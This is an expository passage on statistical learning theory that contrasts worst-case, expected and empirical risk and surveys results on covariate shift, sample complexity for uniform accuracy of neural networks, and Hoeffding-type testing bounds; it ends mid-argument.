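# Worst-case and expected risk when training data come from one fixed distribution

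## What are worst-case, expected and empirical risk?

In supervised learning, a program receives inputs together with their correct outputs and produces a rule for predicting the outputs of new inputs. The input might be a patient's test results, and the output whether the patient has a certain disease. Almost any such rule makes mistakes. The loss measures how bad each prediction is, and risk summarises the losses in a single number. Worst-case risk is the loss on the worst prediction, expected risk is the average loss over inputs from some probability distribution, and empirical risk is the average loss over the examples collected. These numbers can differ by a factor of a thousand for the same rule, so it matters a good deal which one a learner tries to minimise.

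### The set-up

The domain $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of inputs that the rule has to handle. In the medical case, it contains every combination of test results that a patient could have. The target function $f^*$ is the unknown rule that gives the correct output for each input. The learner produces a model $f$, another function from inputs to outputs, which is meant to agree with $f^*$. A loss $\ell(f(x), f^*(x))$ measures how wrong the model is on one input $x$. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For numerical predictions, a common choice is the squared difference between $f(x)$ and $f^*(x)$.

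In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik describes learning in terms of three components. A generator draws inputs independently from a "fixed but unknown" distribution, a supervisor returns an output for each input, and a learning machine picks one function from a given set. The supervisor may return different outputs for the same input, as when two patients have identical test results but only one is ill, and then no model can be perfect. In *ECE 543*, their lecture notes on statistical learning theory, Hajek and Raginsky (2019) prove that the best classifier in a two-class problem predicts "ill" wherever the probability of illness is at least one half, and even that classifier is sometimes wrong. In *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024) leave out this noise and assume that each input has one correct output, so a perfect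 model has zero loss everywhere and any loss is due to the model.

The training examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution $p$, called the training distribution. "Independently" means that one example carries no information about which input will come next. "Fixed" means that $p$ is the same for every example, and the usual theory assumes that the inputs the model receives in use also come from $p$. Nobody needs to know what $p$ is, but the assumption is still strong. Successive frames of a video are not independent, and spammers change their messages once a filter starts to catch them. Some link between past and future data is necessary, however, and Holland and Tanabe (2023) point out in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* that a sample with no relation to the test data would be useless. Independent draws from one distribution are the standard way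 to supply that link.

### Three formulas

The worst-case risk of a model is the largest loss anywhere in the domain:

$$r_{\text{wc}}(f) = \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \ell(f(x), f^*(x)).$$

To have a low worst-case risk, a model must be nearly right on every input, however rarely that input occurs. Under the zero-one loss, worst-case risk is 0 for a perfect classifier and 1 for any other, so a classifier that is wrong on a single input scores the same as one that is wrong everywhere. Adding inputs to the domain $\mathcal{X}$ can raise the worst-case risk but never lower it. For some problems it is infinite. Holland and Tanabe give the example of guessing a number drawn from a normal distribution, with squared error as the loss. Normal draws have no upper limit, so the worst-case loss is infinite whatever the guess. Loukas and colleagues avoid part of this problem by working on a compact (closed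 and bounded) domain. A harder problem is that a learner with a finite sample cannot in general minimise worst-case risk.

Expected risk replaces the maximum with an average:

$$r_{\text{exp}}(f; p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\ell(f(x), f^*(x))\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}$ stands for the average over inputs drawn from $p$. Under the zero-one loss, expected risk is the probability that the model gets a random input wrong. A mistake on a common input therefore adds more to expected risk than a mistake on a rare one. In a continuous domain, a mistake at a single point adds nothing if $p$ has a density, but it is enough to raise the worst-case risk to 1. Expected risk depends on $p$, so a claim that a classifier has an error rate of 0.1% is incomplete unless it specifies the distribution of inputs.

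Neither quantity is available to the learner directly, since both involve the correct outputs for inputs that nobody has labelled. What the learner can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the $n$ examples in hand:

$$\hat{r}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), f^*(x_i)).$$

A small empirical risk requires only that the model do well on these particular inputs. If someone fixed the model before drawing the examples, the empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of the expected risk under $p$, just as the share of heads in a run of tosses is an unbiased estimate of a coin's probability of heads. But if the learner picks the model because it fits those same examples, the empirical risk can be much lower than the expected risk. For example, a lookup table that memorises the sample and answers at random elsewhere has an empirical risk of 0. Practitioners therefore hold back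 some examples, called the validation set, and measure the error on those.

### A classifier on the unit square

In this example, the domain is a square with sides of length 1, so each input is a pair of measurements between 0 and 1. The target function assigns each point to one of two classes. A classifier $f$ agrees with it everywhere except in an error region $E$, a square in one corner with sides of length 0.1. This region covers 1% of the area, but the training distribution $p$ gives it only 0.1% of the probability. Under the uniform distribution $u$, the probability of any region is its area.

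The classifier's loss is 1 on $E$ and 0 elsewhere. Its worst-case risk is 1 because $E$ is not empty. Its expected risk is the probability of $E$, which is 0.001 under $p$ and 0.01 under $u$.

The empirical risk depends on which examples are drawn. Suppose we test $f$ on 1,000 fresh examples from $p$. On average, one of them falls in $E$. The probability that none does, so that $f$ gets a perfect score, is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. With 1,000 examples from $u$, that probability is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so the test would almost certainly expose the fault. A perfect score on a sample from $p$ is therefore compatible with a worst-case risk of 1.

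For someone who will use the classifier on inputs from the same source as the training data, the relevant figure is 0.001 and the corner hardly matters. It is less clear which figure is relevant when the user does not know where future inputs will fall.

### Covariate shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs (which statisticians call covariates) while the correct output for each input stays the same. A hospital might train a diagnostic model on its own patients and then share it with a clinic whose patients are much older. A given test result still implies the same diagnosis, so $f^*$ has not changed, but results that were rare at the hospital are common at the clinic. Covariate shift is a milder problem than a change in $f^*$, because every old label remains correct. If a new variant of the disease altered what a given test result implies, $f^*$ would change and some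 of the old labels would be wrong.

It can do plenty of damage all the same. Write $q$ for the distribution of inputs in use. Under the zero-one loss the expected risk under $q$ equals the probability that $q$ gives to the error region:

$$r_{\text{exp}}(f; q) = q(E).$$

If 20% of the inputs in use fall in the corner of the unit square, the error rate is 20%, which is 200 times the rate under $p$. If all of them do, the classifier is always wrong. Because the classifier has not changed, its error rate on a validation set from $p$ would still be about 0.001. A shift can also lower the error rate, to 0 if $q$ avoids the corner altogether. So a user can infer little about performance under $q$ from expected risk under $p$ alone. If the user knows something about $q$, one standard remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that are common in use. Shimodaira proposed a version of this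 in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000).

The worst-case risk stays at 1 throughout, because its definition does not involve a distribution over inputs. It equals the largest expected risk over all distributions on the domain, because an average cannot exceed the maximum, and a distribution that puts all its probability on the worst input attains it. A bound on worst-case risk therefore bounds the error under every covariate shift that stays inside $\mathcal{X}$, whereas a bound on expected risk under $p$ covers only that distribution. Other measures fall between these two by taking the largest expected risk over a limited family of distributions. Defining that family requires a way to measure how spread out a distribution is, or how far it is from another.

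### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures spread. For a distribution with density $q$ on the domain it is

$$H(q) = -\int_{\mathcal{X}} q(x) \log q(x)\, dx,$$

and with the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. The more evenly a distribution covers the domain, the higher its entropy. On a bounded domain the uniform distribution has the highest entropy of all, and it equals the logarithm of the domain's volume. The unit square has area 1, so there $H(u) = \log 1 = 0$ and every other distribution has negative entropy. That looks odd, but only differences between entropies matter for present purposes.

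The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right].$$

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

Suppose that $q$ spreads its probability evenly over the left half of the unit square and puts none on the right half. Its density on the left is 2. Its entropy is $-\log 2$, about $-0.69$ nats, and its KL divergence from the uniform distribution is $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. The match is no accident. The density of $u$ is constant, and so for any $q$ on the domain

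$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, u) = H(u) - H(q).$$

The distance from uniform, in this sense, equals the shortfall in entropy. The order of the arguments matters, however. $D_{\text{KL}}(u \,\|\, q)$ is infinite here because $u$ puts half of its probability where $q$ puts none.

A distribution spread evenly over the error region $E$ alone has density 100 there and is $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats, from uniform. The classifier is always wrong under that distribution.

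### Where the two outlooks come from

The mathematician Abraham Wald introduced the idea of guarding against the worst case to statistics. In 1939 he published a paper that treated estimation and hypothesis testing as instances of one problem, making a decision under uncertainty, and one of his solutions was to minimise the maximum risk. Scholars have disagreed about how much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on game theory, according to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008).

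The mature version is in Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). A statistician has to choose a procedure for turning data into a decision, such as whether to accept a batch of manufactured goods after inspecting a few of them. The statistician knows only that the distribution generating the data belongs to some class. For each distribution in the class, Wald defines the procedure's risk as the expected loss from a wrong decision plus the expected cost of collecting the data. One procedure may have lower risk than another under some distributions and higher risk under others. A statistician who has prior probabilities for the distributions can naturally use them to minimise the average risk, and Wald calls the result a Bayes solution. If the statistician has no such probabilities, Wald thinks it generally reasonable to choose the minimax solution, the procedure whose largest risk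 is smallest. He compares the problem to a game in which Nature picks the distribution and the experimenter picks the procedure. He admits that Nature can hardly be said to want the experimenter to lose, but finds it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did. Under fairly weak conditions, a minimax solution is also a Bayes solution for the prior that makes the lowest achievable average risk as high as possible.

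Wald takes the maximum over unknown distributions, and his risk is already an average under each of them, while the worst-case risk $r_{\text{wc}}$ defined above takes the maximum over single inputs. His approach most resembles the measures that take a maximum over a family of distributions. Holland and Tanabe note that Wald also uses the word "risk" differently from machine learning. His risk averages over the data that the statistician might have collected, so it measures the performance of a procedure, while expected risk in machine learning measures the performance of one trained model on new inputs.

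Machine learning's focus on average performance has a separate history, which Holland and Tanabe trace to the perceptron, an early learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt described in the late 1950s. A 1962 proof showed that the perceptron's training procedure reaches zero errors on the training data whenever a flat boundary can separate the two classes. The proof did not show how well the perceptron would do on new data. In 1971 Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis provided the tools to answer that question by bounding the gap between the frequency of error in a sample and the true probability of error for all the candidate classifiers at once. Vapnik later stated the general principle of empirical risk minimisation. The goal is to find the function with the lowest expected risk, but the learner cannot compute that risk, so it picks the function with the lowest empirical risk instead. In 1984 Leslie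 Valiant introduced computer scientists to a closely related requirement, and expected loss has been the central criterion in most textbooks on learning theory since.

Vapnik's theory also has a worst-case element, because his bounds on the gap between empirical and expected risk hold for any distribution, even the least favorable one. But he measures expected risk under the same distribution that generates the training examples, and that condition fails under covariate shift.

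## Why can finite samples not minimise worst-case risk, and when can they?

Loukas and colleagues call minimising worst-case risk "a holy grail of supervised learning", but say that a learner generally cannot do it from observations unless it sees every input with its correct output. They consider this easy to deduce and give no proof. The proof is short, and each exception comes from an assumption that invalidates one of its steps.

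### Two targets and one unseen input

Take a two-class problem and a sample of $n$ labelled inputs that does not contain some input $x'$ in the domain. Let $f_0$ be a target function that fits the sample and assigns $x'$ to class 0. Let $f_1$ be the same function except that it assigns $x'$ to class 1.

Both targets would have produced the same sample, so the learner behaves the same way for both. A deterministic learner returns one model, whose prediction at $x'$ is wrong for one of the two targets, and a single error makes the worst-case risk 1. A randomised learner predicts class 0 at $x'$ with some probability $a$, so it errs there with probability $1-a$ if the target is $f_0$ and $a$ if the target is $f_1$. These probabilities sum to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more.

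The argument also gives a bound if we fix $x'$ before drawing the sample. Let $p(x')$ be the probability that one draw produces $x'$. The sample misses $x'$ with probability $(1-p(x'))^n$. The two error probabilities add up to at least that number, so one of them is at least $(1-p(x'))^n/2$. If $p$ has a density, as on the unit square, any single point has probability zero, and this bound is 1/2 however large the sample. In a finite domain the bound shrinks as $n$ grows. With 1,000 equally likely inputs and 1,000 draws, it is about 0.18.

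That figure is for one input, and a sample of this size misses about 368 of the 1,000. Suppose a fair coin toss sets the correct class of each input. A learner then classifies all $k$ unseen inputs correctly with probability $2^{-k}$, which is about $10^{-111}$ for $k = 368$. This probability is an average over targets, so for at least one target the learner's chance of getting them all right is no higher than this.

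The argument holds for any model size and any amount of computing power, but it requires both $f_0$ and $f_1$ to be possible targets. It therefore does not apply to a learner that knows enough about the target to rule out one of them before seeing any data.

### The no-free-lunch theorem is about expected risk

The no-free-lunch theorem, which people sometimes cite for this impossibility, is about average error rather than worst-case risk. In *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), David Wolpert averaged error over inputs outside the training sample, and then over all possible target functions with equal weight. Every learning algorithm has the same average error by this measure, which is 1/2 for two classes and zero-one loss, so an algorithm that beats guessing on some targets must do worse than guessing on others.

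Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David give the usual textbook version in *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014). For any learner and any sample size $n$ smaller than half the number of inputs in the domain, there is a distribution and a target for which the learner's expected risk is at least 1/8, with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the sample, even though a perfect classifier exists. The proof spreads the probability evenly over $2n$ inputs and sets their classes by coin tosses. The sample contains at most $n$ of these inputs, so at least half of the probability lies on unseen inputs, where the average error is 1/2. Averaged over samples and targets, the expected risk is therefore at least 1/4, so for some target its average over samples is at least 1/4. A quantity between 0 and 1 whose mean is at least 1/4 must reach 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

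The theorem requires a domain at least twice as large as the sample because it must establish errors on inputs that carry a sizeable share of the probability. The two-target argument requires only one unseen input, which may have zero probability. Knowledge about the target can therefore lower expected risk without lowering worst-case risk.

For example, suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct class is known to be 0 below some threshold and 1 above it. After 1,000 uniform draws, the true threshold is known to lie between two neighbouring samples that are typically about 0.002 apart. Any guess inside that gap has an expected risk no larger than the gap. But unless the guess is exactly right, the model is wrong on the inputs between the guess and the true threshold, so its worst-case risk is 1. A learner that chooses which inputs to have labelled can halve the gap with each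 label, but some gap remains after any finite number of labels.

Average error can also be hard to reduce when the learner knows nothing about the target. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) repeats the well-known result that, unless one assumes the target has some smoothness, the mean squared error in regression can fall arbitrarily slowly as the sample grows.

### Does it help to know that the target is a neural network?

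Zero-one loss makes the threshold example a little harsh, because even a tiny misplacement counts as total failure. With numerical outputs, a learner can instead aim for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every input. This bounds the largest absolute error over the domain, known as the uniform or sup-norm error. The two-target argument still applies, because if two targets match on the sample but differ by $2h$ at some input, any prediction there is at least $h$ away from one of them.

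Real targets also have structure, and a target that behaves differently at one isolated point seems contrived. *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) assumes a great deal of structure, namely that the target is itself a neural network of known size. A neural network passes its input through several layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, and most layers then apply a simple function, the activation, to each sum. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the activation is $\max(0, t)$, so the network's graph consists of flat pieces joined at kinks.

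Suppose that the target can be any ReLU network with $d$ inputs, $L \geq 3$ layers of width up to $3d$, and coefficients between $-c$ and $c$. The learner knows all of this and receives the exact value of the target at $m$ inputs in the cube $[0,1]^d$. To guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere in the cube, it needs

$$m \;\geq\; \left(\frac{\Omega}{32\,d\,\varepsilon}\right)^{d}, \qquad \Omega = \frac{c^L (3d)^{L-1}}{48}.$$

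For $\varepsilon = 1/1024$, the right-hand side simplifies to $2^d \, c^{dL} \, (3d)^{d(L-2)}$. With $d = 15$, $c = 2$ and $L = 7$, that is about $10^{160}$ samples for a network with only 11,116 coefficients. Berner and colleagues point out that the number of samples exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe.

### The proof by narrow bumps

The proof replaces the unseen point with an unseen region. For a centre $y$ and a large number $M$, consider the bump

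$$\vartheta(x) = \max\Big\{0,\; 1 - M\big(|x_1 - y_1| + \dots + |x_d - y_d|\big)\Big\}.$$

The bump has height 1 at $y$ and is zero outside a cube of side $2/M$ around $y$. A ReLU network can build a scaled version of it in the first two layers and amplify it in later ones. A layer of width $3d$ with all weights equal to $c$ multiplies the bump by $3dc$, which is 90 in the example above. Deeper networks can therefore contain steeper bumps, which is why the bound grows with depth.

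Berner and colleagues place at least $4^d m$ such bumps on a grid without overlap. Each of the $m$ samples can fall inside at most one bump, so most bumps contain no sample. The target could be one of these empty bumps, scaled to height $h$, or its negative. Every sample value is zero in both cases, so the learner returns the same model, which is off by at least $h$ at the bump's centre for at least one of the two targets.

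The limits on the coefficients determine how steep a bump can be, so its maximum height $h$ is proportional to its width, which is proportional to $m^{-1/d}$. The guaranteed error therefore falls no faster than $m^{-1/d}$. To halve it, the learner needs $2^d$ times as many samples, or 32,768 times as many when $d = 15$.

Letting the learner choose each input based on earlier answers does not help. When the target is zero everywhere, such a learner queries some set of inputs. If the target is instead a bump that avoids all of those inputs, the learner gets the same answers, so it makes the same queries and cannot tell the bump from zero. Randomising does not help much either. In any one run, the learner samples no inputs from at least half of the bumps, so the error averaged over all the bumps and both signs is at least $h/2$, and some target must have an expected error of at least $h/2$.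 The argument still holds if the learner can observe derivatives of the target, because those are also zero outside the bump.

Missing a bump hardly changes the average error, however, because the bump occupies at most $4^{-d}/m$ of the cube. For $d = 15$ that is less than a billionth of $1/m$. Standard results in learning theory bound the number of samples needed for a small mean squared error by a polynomial in $d$, so a reasonable amount of data is enough to learn the same networks to small average error, though finding the best fit may still take too much computation.

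The figure of $10^{160}$ is so large because these settings let the bumps in the proof rise by almost six billion per unit of input, and an accuracy of 1/1024 is demanding for a function that steep. Tighter limits on the coefficients make the bound much weaker. If the squares of the coefficients in each weight matrix, and in each layer's list of constant terms, sum to at most 1, the bound becomes $(1/(768\,d\,\varepsilon))^d$. For $d = 15$, this exceeds one sample only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00009. At a tenth of that $\varepsilon$, it is $10^{15}$ samples. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that under strong regularisation the exponential growth appears only at very small $\varepsilon$.

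A related result does not assume a fixed architecture. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, consider functions that ReLU networks with $n$ nonzero coefficients can approximate to within $n^{-\alpha}$ everywhere. With $N$ samples, the sup-norm error for these functions cannot shrink faster than roughly $N^{-1/d}$, however large $\alpha$ is, because the samples do not identify the small network that fits the target almost perfectly. If polynomials approximated the functions at the same rate, $N$ samples would give an error of about $N^{-\alpha}$.

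### What trained networks do

Berner and colleagues also trained 8,640 networks to see how ordinary deep learning compares. These "student" networks learned from labels supplied by "teacher" networks with random coefficients. The researchers used 40 teachers for each input dimension (1 and 3) and sample sizes from 100 to 100,000. For each combination of teacher and sample size, they tried three student widths, three batch sizes and three random seeds. They then measured the errors on about 17 million test points.

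For each sample size, they looked at the training set-up that did best on its hardest teacher. The largest error was clearly above the average error, and in one dimension the largest error seemed to level off as the sample grew. In one case with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027 and the average absolute error was 0.00024. Spikes in the teacher that fell between the samples caused the large error, much as in the proof. But three dimensions are too few to test the very fast growth that the theorem predicts in high dimensions.

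The paper opens with an experiment in which a 22-layer ReLU network learned the function $\log(\sin(50x)+2) + \sin(5x)$ from 1,000 random samples. Its average error was 0.0028 and its largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times as much. The samples contained enough information to do better. Straight lines between neighbouring samples would keep the error to about 0.03 across a gap of 0.01, which is wide for 1,000 random points in an interval of length 1. The experiment therefore demonstrates a weakness of the training procedure, while the theorem is about targets that no procedure could recover.

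The theorem has three limits, all stated in the paper. It applies only to ReLU networks. It is a worst case over targets, so it shows that every learner recovers at least one network badly but leaves open whether such networks are typical. And the bound may not apply to a learner that knows more than the architecture.

### Smooth networks and exact labels

The restriction to ReLU matters. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) shows that when the activation is tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, the exact values of a network with $P$ coefficients at almost any $2P+1$ inputs determine the function everywhere. For the architecture with 11,116 coefficients, 22,233 samples would be enough.

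The bump argument fails here because a tanh network cannot be exactly zero on a whole region unless it is zero everywhere. Any bump therefore leaves some trace outside its own region, and $2P+1$ exact values are enough to pick it up. But the trace may be extremely faint. Grohs and Trödler prove that for two networks $u$ and $v$ with coefficients in a suitable bounded set,

$$\max_{x} |u(x) - v(x)| \;\leq\; \frac{1}{\delta}\, \max_{i} |u(x_i) - v(x_i)|,$$

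where the $x_i$ are the samples and $\delta$ is a positive constant. The set has to exclude degenerate cases, such as two identical neurons in one layer. They note that $1/\delta$ can be large, and it multiplies every error in the labels. If $\delta$ were $10^{-9}$, label errors of one in a million would allow an error of 1,000 elsewhere.

Their earlier work suggests that this is a real obstacle. When a learner sees only rounded values of a tanh network, its worst-case $L^p$ error falls no faster than $m^{-1/p}$ in the number of samples $m$, up to a sample count that can grow exponentially with depth. (The $L^p$ error is an average that gives more weight to large errors as $p$ increases.) For large $p$, this rate is very slow. Also, the training methods that Grohs and Trödler analyse are guaranteed to find the right network only if they start close enough to it. So the result shows that finitely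 many samples can sometimes determine a neural network, but it doesn't provide a practical method for achieving low worst-case risk.

### Finite domains, polynomials and Lipschitz targets

The simplest exception is a finite domain that the learner sees in full. Then there is no unseen $x'$, and a lookup table has a worst-case risk of zero. A learner that can choose its inputs needs one label for each of the $N$ inputs. Random sampling takes longer because it repeats inputs. If the inputs are equally likely, seeing them all takes on the order of $N \log N$ draws, by the coupon collector's theorem. For $N = 1{,}000$, the average is about 7,500 draws. *Optimal Dimension-Free Sampling for Regularized Classification* (2026) uses this theorem to show that smaller uniform samples miss something important. If the inputs are not equally likely, the learner must wait for the rarest one, and an input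 with a probability of one in a million takes a million draws on average to appear. Finite domains can also be very large, since a patient record with 30 yes-or-no results has more than a billion possible values.

Low-degree polynomials are an exception even on an infinite domain. If the target is a polynomial in one variable of degree less than $m$, then exact values at any $m$ distinct inputs determine it. If two such polynomials agreed at all $m$ inputs, their difference would have $m$ roots and a degree below $m$, so it would have to be zero. The second target that the argument relies on therefore does not exist. Berner and colleagues mention similar results for polynomials in many variables with few nonzero terms. Noise can also cause large errors here. With 21 equally spaced inputs and a polynomial of degree 20, a small error in the labels can grow about 10,000-fold between the samples,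 though a better choice of inputs avoids most of this.

Polynomials are a very special class. A more modest assumption is that the target does not change too fast. A function is Lipschitz with constant $K$ if

$$|f^*(x) - f^*(x')| \leq K \, \|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x' \in \mathcal{X}.$$

If the target function is $K$-Lipschitz, a learner can give each input the label of the nearest sample. When every input in the domain lies within distance $r$ of some sample, the error is at most $Kr$ everywhere.

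Let $K = 1$ and let the tolerance be 0.05. On the interval from 0 to 1, 10 samples at 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95 are enough, because every input is within 0.05 of one of them. In $d$ dimensions, measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. A grid with 10 points along each axis achieves the same tolerance with $10^d$ samples, which is ten billion for $d = 10$.

No method can guarantee an error of at most 0.05 at every input with fewer than $10^d$ samples. Let $g(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest sample. Both $g$ and $-g$ are Lipschitz with constant 1, and both are zero at every sample. The training data are therefore the same for both functions, so at the input farthest from the samples, any method's error on one of them is at least the distance to the nearest sample. Keeping the error within 0.05 requires a sample within 0.05 of every input. Each sample covers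 a cube of side 0.1 and volume $0.1^d$, so covering the domain takes at least $10^d$ samples.

With ordinary Euclidean distance, the grid needs more points. Berner and colleagues show that a grid with $k$ points along each axis leaves an error of up to $K\sqrt{d}/(2k)$. In ten dimensions, the tolerance of 0.05 then requires 32 points along each axis, or about $10^{15}$ in all. They use the same grid to prove an upper bound in the network problem, relying only on a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the networks in the class. The resulting error falls as $m^{-1/d}$, the same rate as in their lower bound. Knowing that the target is a ReLU network therefore doesn't improve the rate in $m$ beyond what the Lipschitz bound alone gives.

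For classification, separation between classes plays the role of the Lipschitz condition. If inputs from different classes always lie more than $r$ apart, and every input lies within $r$ of some sample, then the nearest sample always has the correct class, so predicting that class gives zero worst-case risk. This requires a domain with empty space between the classes. If two classes fill the unit square, they must touch somewhere, and a learner with finitely many samples will generally misplace the boundary.

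### Smooth targets and noisy labels

Exact labels are rare in statistics. In the standard regression problem, each label is $f^*(x)$ plus random noise, and the learner has to average nearby labels as well as cover the domain. Charles Stone worked out the best possible rates in papers of 1980 and 1982. Suppose that the target has smoothness $\beta$, which roughly means that its derivatives up to order $\beta$ are bounded. As Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, summarises the result, the largest error of the best estimator falls, up to logarithmic factors, as

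$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta + d)}.$$

For $\beta = 1$ in one dimension, the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes 8 times as much data. In ten dimensions, the rate is $n^{-1/12}$, so halving the error takes 4,096 times as much. Extra smoothness can make up for extra dimensions, and with $\beta = 10$ in ten dimensions the factor is again 8. But *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024) derives lower bounds on the data needed to guarantee uniform accuracy even for holomorphic functions, which have derivatives of every order, and even when the learner can choose its measurements adaptively.

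The best rate for the root-mean-square error has the same exponent, so for smooth targets a guarantee on every input needs only a logarithmic factor more samples than a guarantee on average. This is because a function with bounded derivatives cannot have a tall, narrow bump, so an error that is large at one point is also large nearby and raises the average. In the ReLU result, by contrast, a guarantee on average takes a polynomial number of samples, while a guarantee on every input takes an astronomical number.

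These rates are for the best estimator, and a neural network trained in the usual way may not attain them. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, study ReLU networks that minimise the squared error on the training data under favourable conditions, with uniformly distributed inputs, bounded noise and a smooth target. For networks within a certain range of widths and depths, they prove that the largest error on the hardest targets can fall no faster than $n^{-1/(d+1)}$, however smooth the targets are. Wild overfitting cannot explain this result, because they assume that the fitted networks have a bounded slope. With 8 inputs and smoothness 8, the root-mean-square error can fall at the optimal rate of $n^{-1/3}$, while the largest error falls no faster than $n^{-1/9}$. At these rates, halving the root-mean-square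 error takes 8 times as much data, and halving the largest error takes at least 512 times as much.

Kinks are the likely cause. Suppose that the error has a slope of at most 1 and reaches $h$ at some point. It is then at least $h/2$ everywhere within a distance of $h/2$, a region whose volume is proportional to $h^d$. This spike in the error therefore adds an amount proportional to $h^{d+2}$ to the mean squared error. If the mean squared error is about $1/n$, then $h$ can be as large as $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. Bounds on higher derivatives would force the spike to be wider, but a ReLU network has no such bounds.

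Imaizumi's remedy is a form of adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, the learner looks within a small distance of each training input for the point where the current model fits the label worst, and then adjusts the model to reduce the loss at that point. Imaizumi shows that this ordinary form can fail for regression. For some targets and noise distributions, with probability at least 1/2, the mean squared error stays above a fixed constant however large the sample. This happens because the label belongs to the original input, and the target may have a different value at the shifted one.

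To correct this, he first computes a rough estimate of the target, for example by averaging the labels of the nearest samples. He then compares the model at each shifted input with the rough estimate there. The corrected method attains Stone's optimal rate up to logarithmic factors. But the rough estimate must converge in the sup norm, and the network reaches the optimal rate only if the rough estimate does. The network's guarantee therefore depends on one that a nearest-neighbour average already has. The error bound also has large constants. With a search distance of 0.1 and ten input variables, it multiplies the squared error of the rough estimate by $10^{20}$.

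Ding and colleagues instead replace ReLU with smooth activations such as SiLU and GELU, which are common in current language models. If the target is a composition of simple functions, each of which is very smooth or depends on only a few variables, the largest error can fall at a rate that depends on those functions and not on $d$. For instance, if each has a single input and smoothness 2, the rate for well-behaved noise is about $n^{-0.33}$. Besides the smooth activation, the theorem assumes bounds on the candidate networks' derivatives of every order, which in effect rule out the narrow bumps in advance.

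Simulations with 8 inputs tested the idea. In one setting, increasing the sample from 512 to 2,048 reduced a small ReLU network's average error by 58% but its largest error by only 28%. For a SiLU network with skip connections (which carry a layer's input forward unchanged), the reductions were 65% and 50%. The SiLU network's largest error was still 1.0, about 4.5 times its average error of 0.22. The true maximum is probably higher, because the search covered only 10,000 random test points, and a grid of that size in eight dimensions would have little more than three points along each axis.

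Imaizumi and Ding and colleagues also both assume that the density of the training distribution stays above some positive constant everywhere in the domain, so every region keeps receiving samples as the training set grows. In the unit-square example of the previous section, the corner where the classifier fails has a tenth of the density it would have under a uniform distribution, so getting the same number of samples there takes ten times as many draws. If $p$ left the corner out, a learner that knew only how smooth the target was could not drive its largest error there to zero, however many samples it had.

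## What does expected risk guarantee, and what does it leave unknown?

Expected risk became the standard target because a learner can estimate it from a modest number of examples and nearly minimise it if the set of candidate models is not too rich. These guarantees hold without knowledge of the target function or the training distribution. But they concern an average, so they do not determine which inputs the model gets wrong or how bad its worst errors are.

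### Testing a fixed model

Suppose that someone fixes a model $f$ and then tests it on $n$ fresh examples from $p$, with a loss between 0 and 1. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 bounds the chance of a misleading result:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat r(f) - r_{\text{exp}}(f;p)| > \varepsilon\big) \;\leq\; 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For the proof, let $Z_i$ be the loss on example $i$ minus the expected risk. For any $\lambda > 0$, the average of the $Z_i$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ exactly when $e^{\lambda \sum Z_i}$ exceeds $e^{\lambda n \varepsilon}$. By Markov's inequality, this probability is at most $e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}$ times the mean of $e^{\lambda \sum Z_i}$. Because the examples are independent, that mean is a product of $n$ factors, each at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. Choosing $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$ gives the bound $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same argument bounds the probability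 that the average is below $-\varepsilon$, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

Hajek and Raginsky introduce the bound with a coin of unknown bias. Testing a classifier is the same problem, because each example is either an error or not. To keep the chance of a misleading result below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$n \;\geq\; \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Measuring an error rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence therefore takes 18,445 examples. The number is the same for a rule with one input variable and for an image classifier with a million. Raising the confidence to 99.9%, which cuts $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1%, only about doubles the sample, whereas halving the margin of error $\varepsilon$ quadruples it.

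A margin of 0.01 is too coarse for a model whose error rate is 0.001. Shrinking the margin to 0.0001 takes 184 million examples by Hoeffding's bound. This figure is pessimistic because the bound holds for every error rate, including 1/2, where the results vary most. For a rate near 0.001, the normal approximation gives about 384,000 examples.

### Choosing a model from a class

The inequality does not apply to a model that the learner chose because it fits the examples. Among enough candidates, some will do well on the sample by luck. Suppose that the learner picks from a finite class $\mathcal{H}$, fixed before it sees the data. The chance that at least one candidate has a misleading empirical risk is at most the sum of the separate chances:

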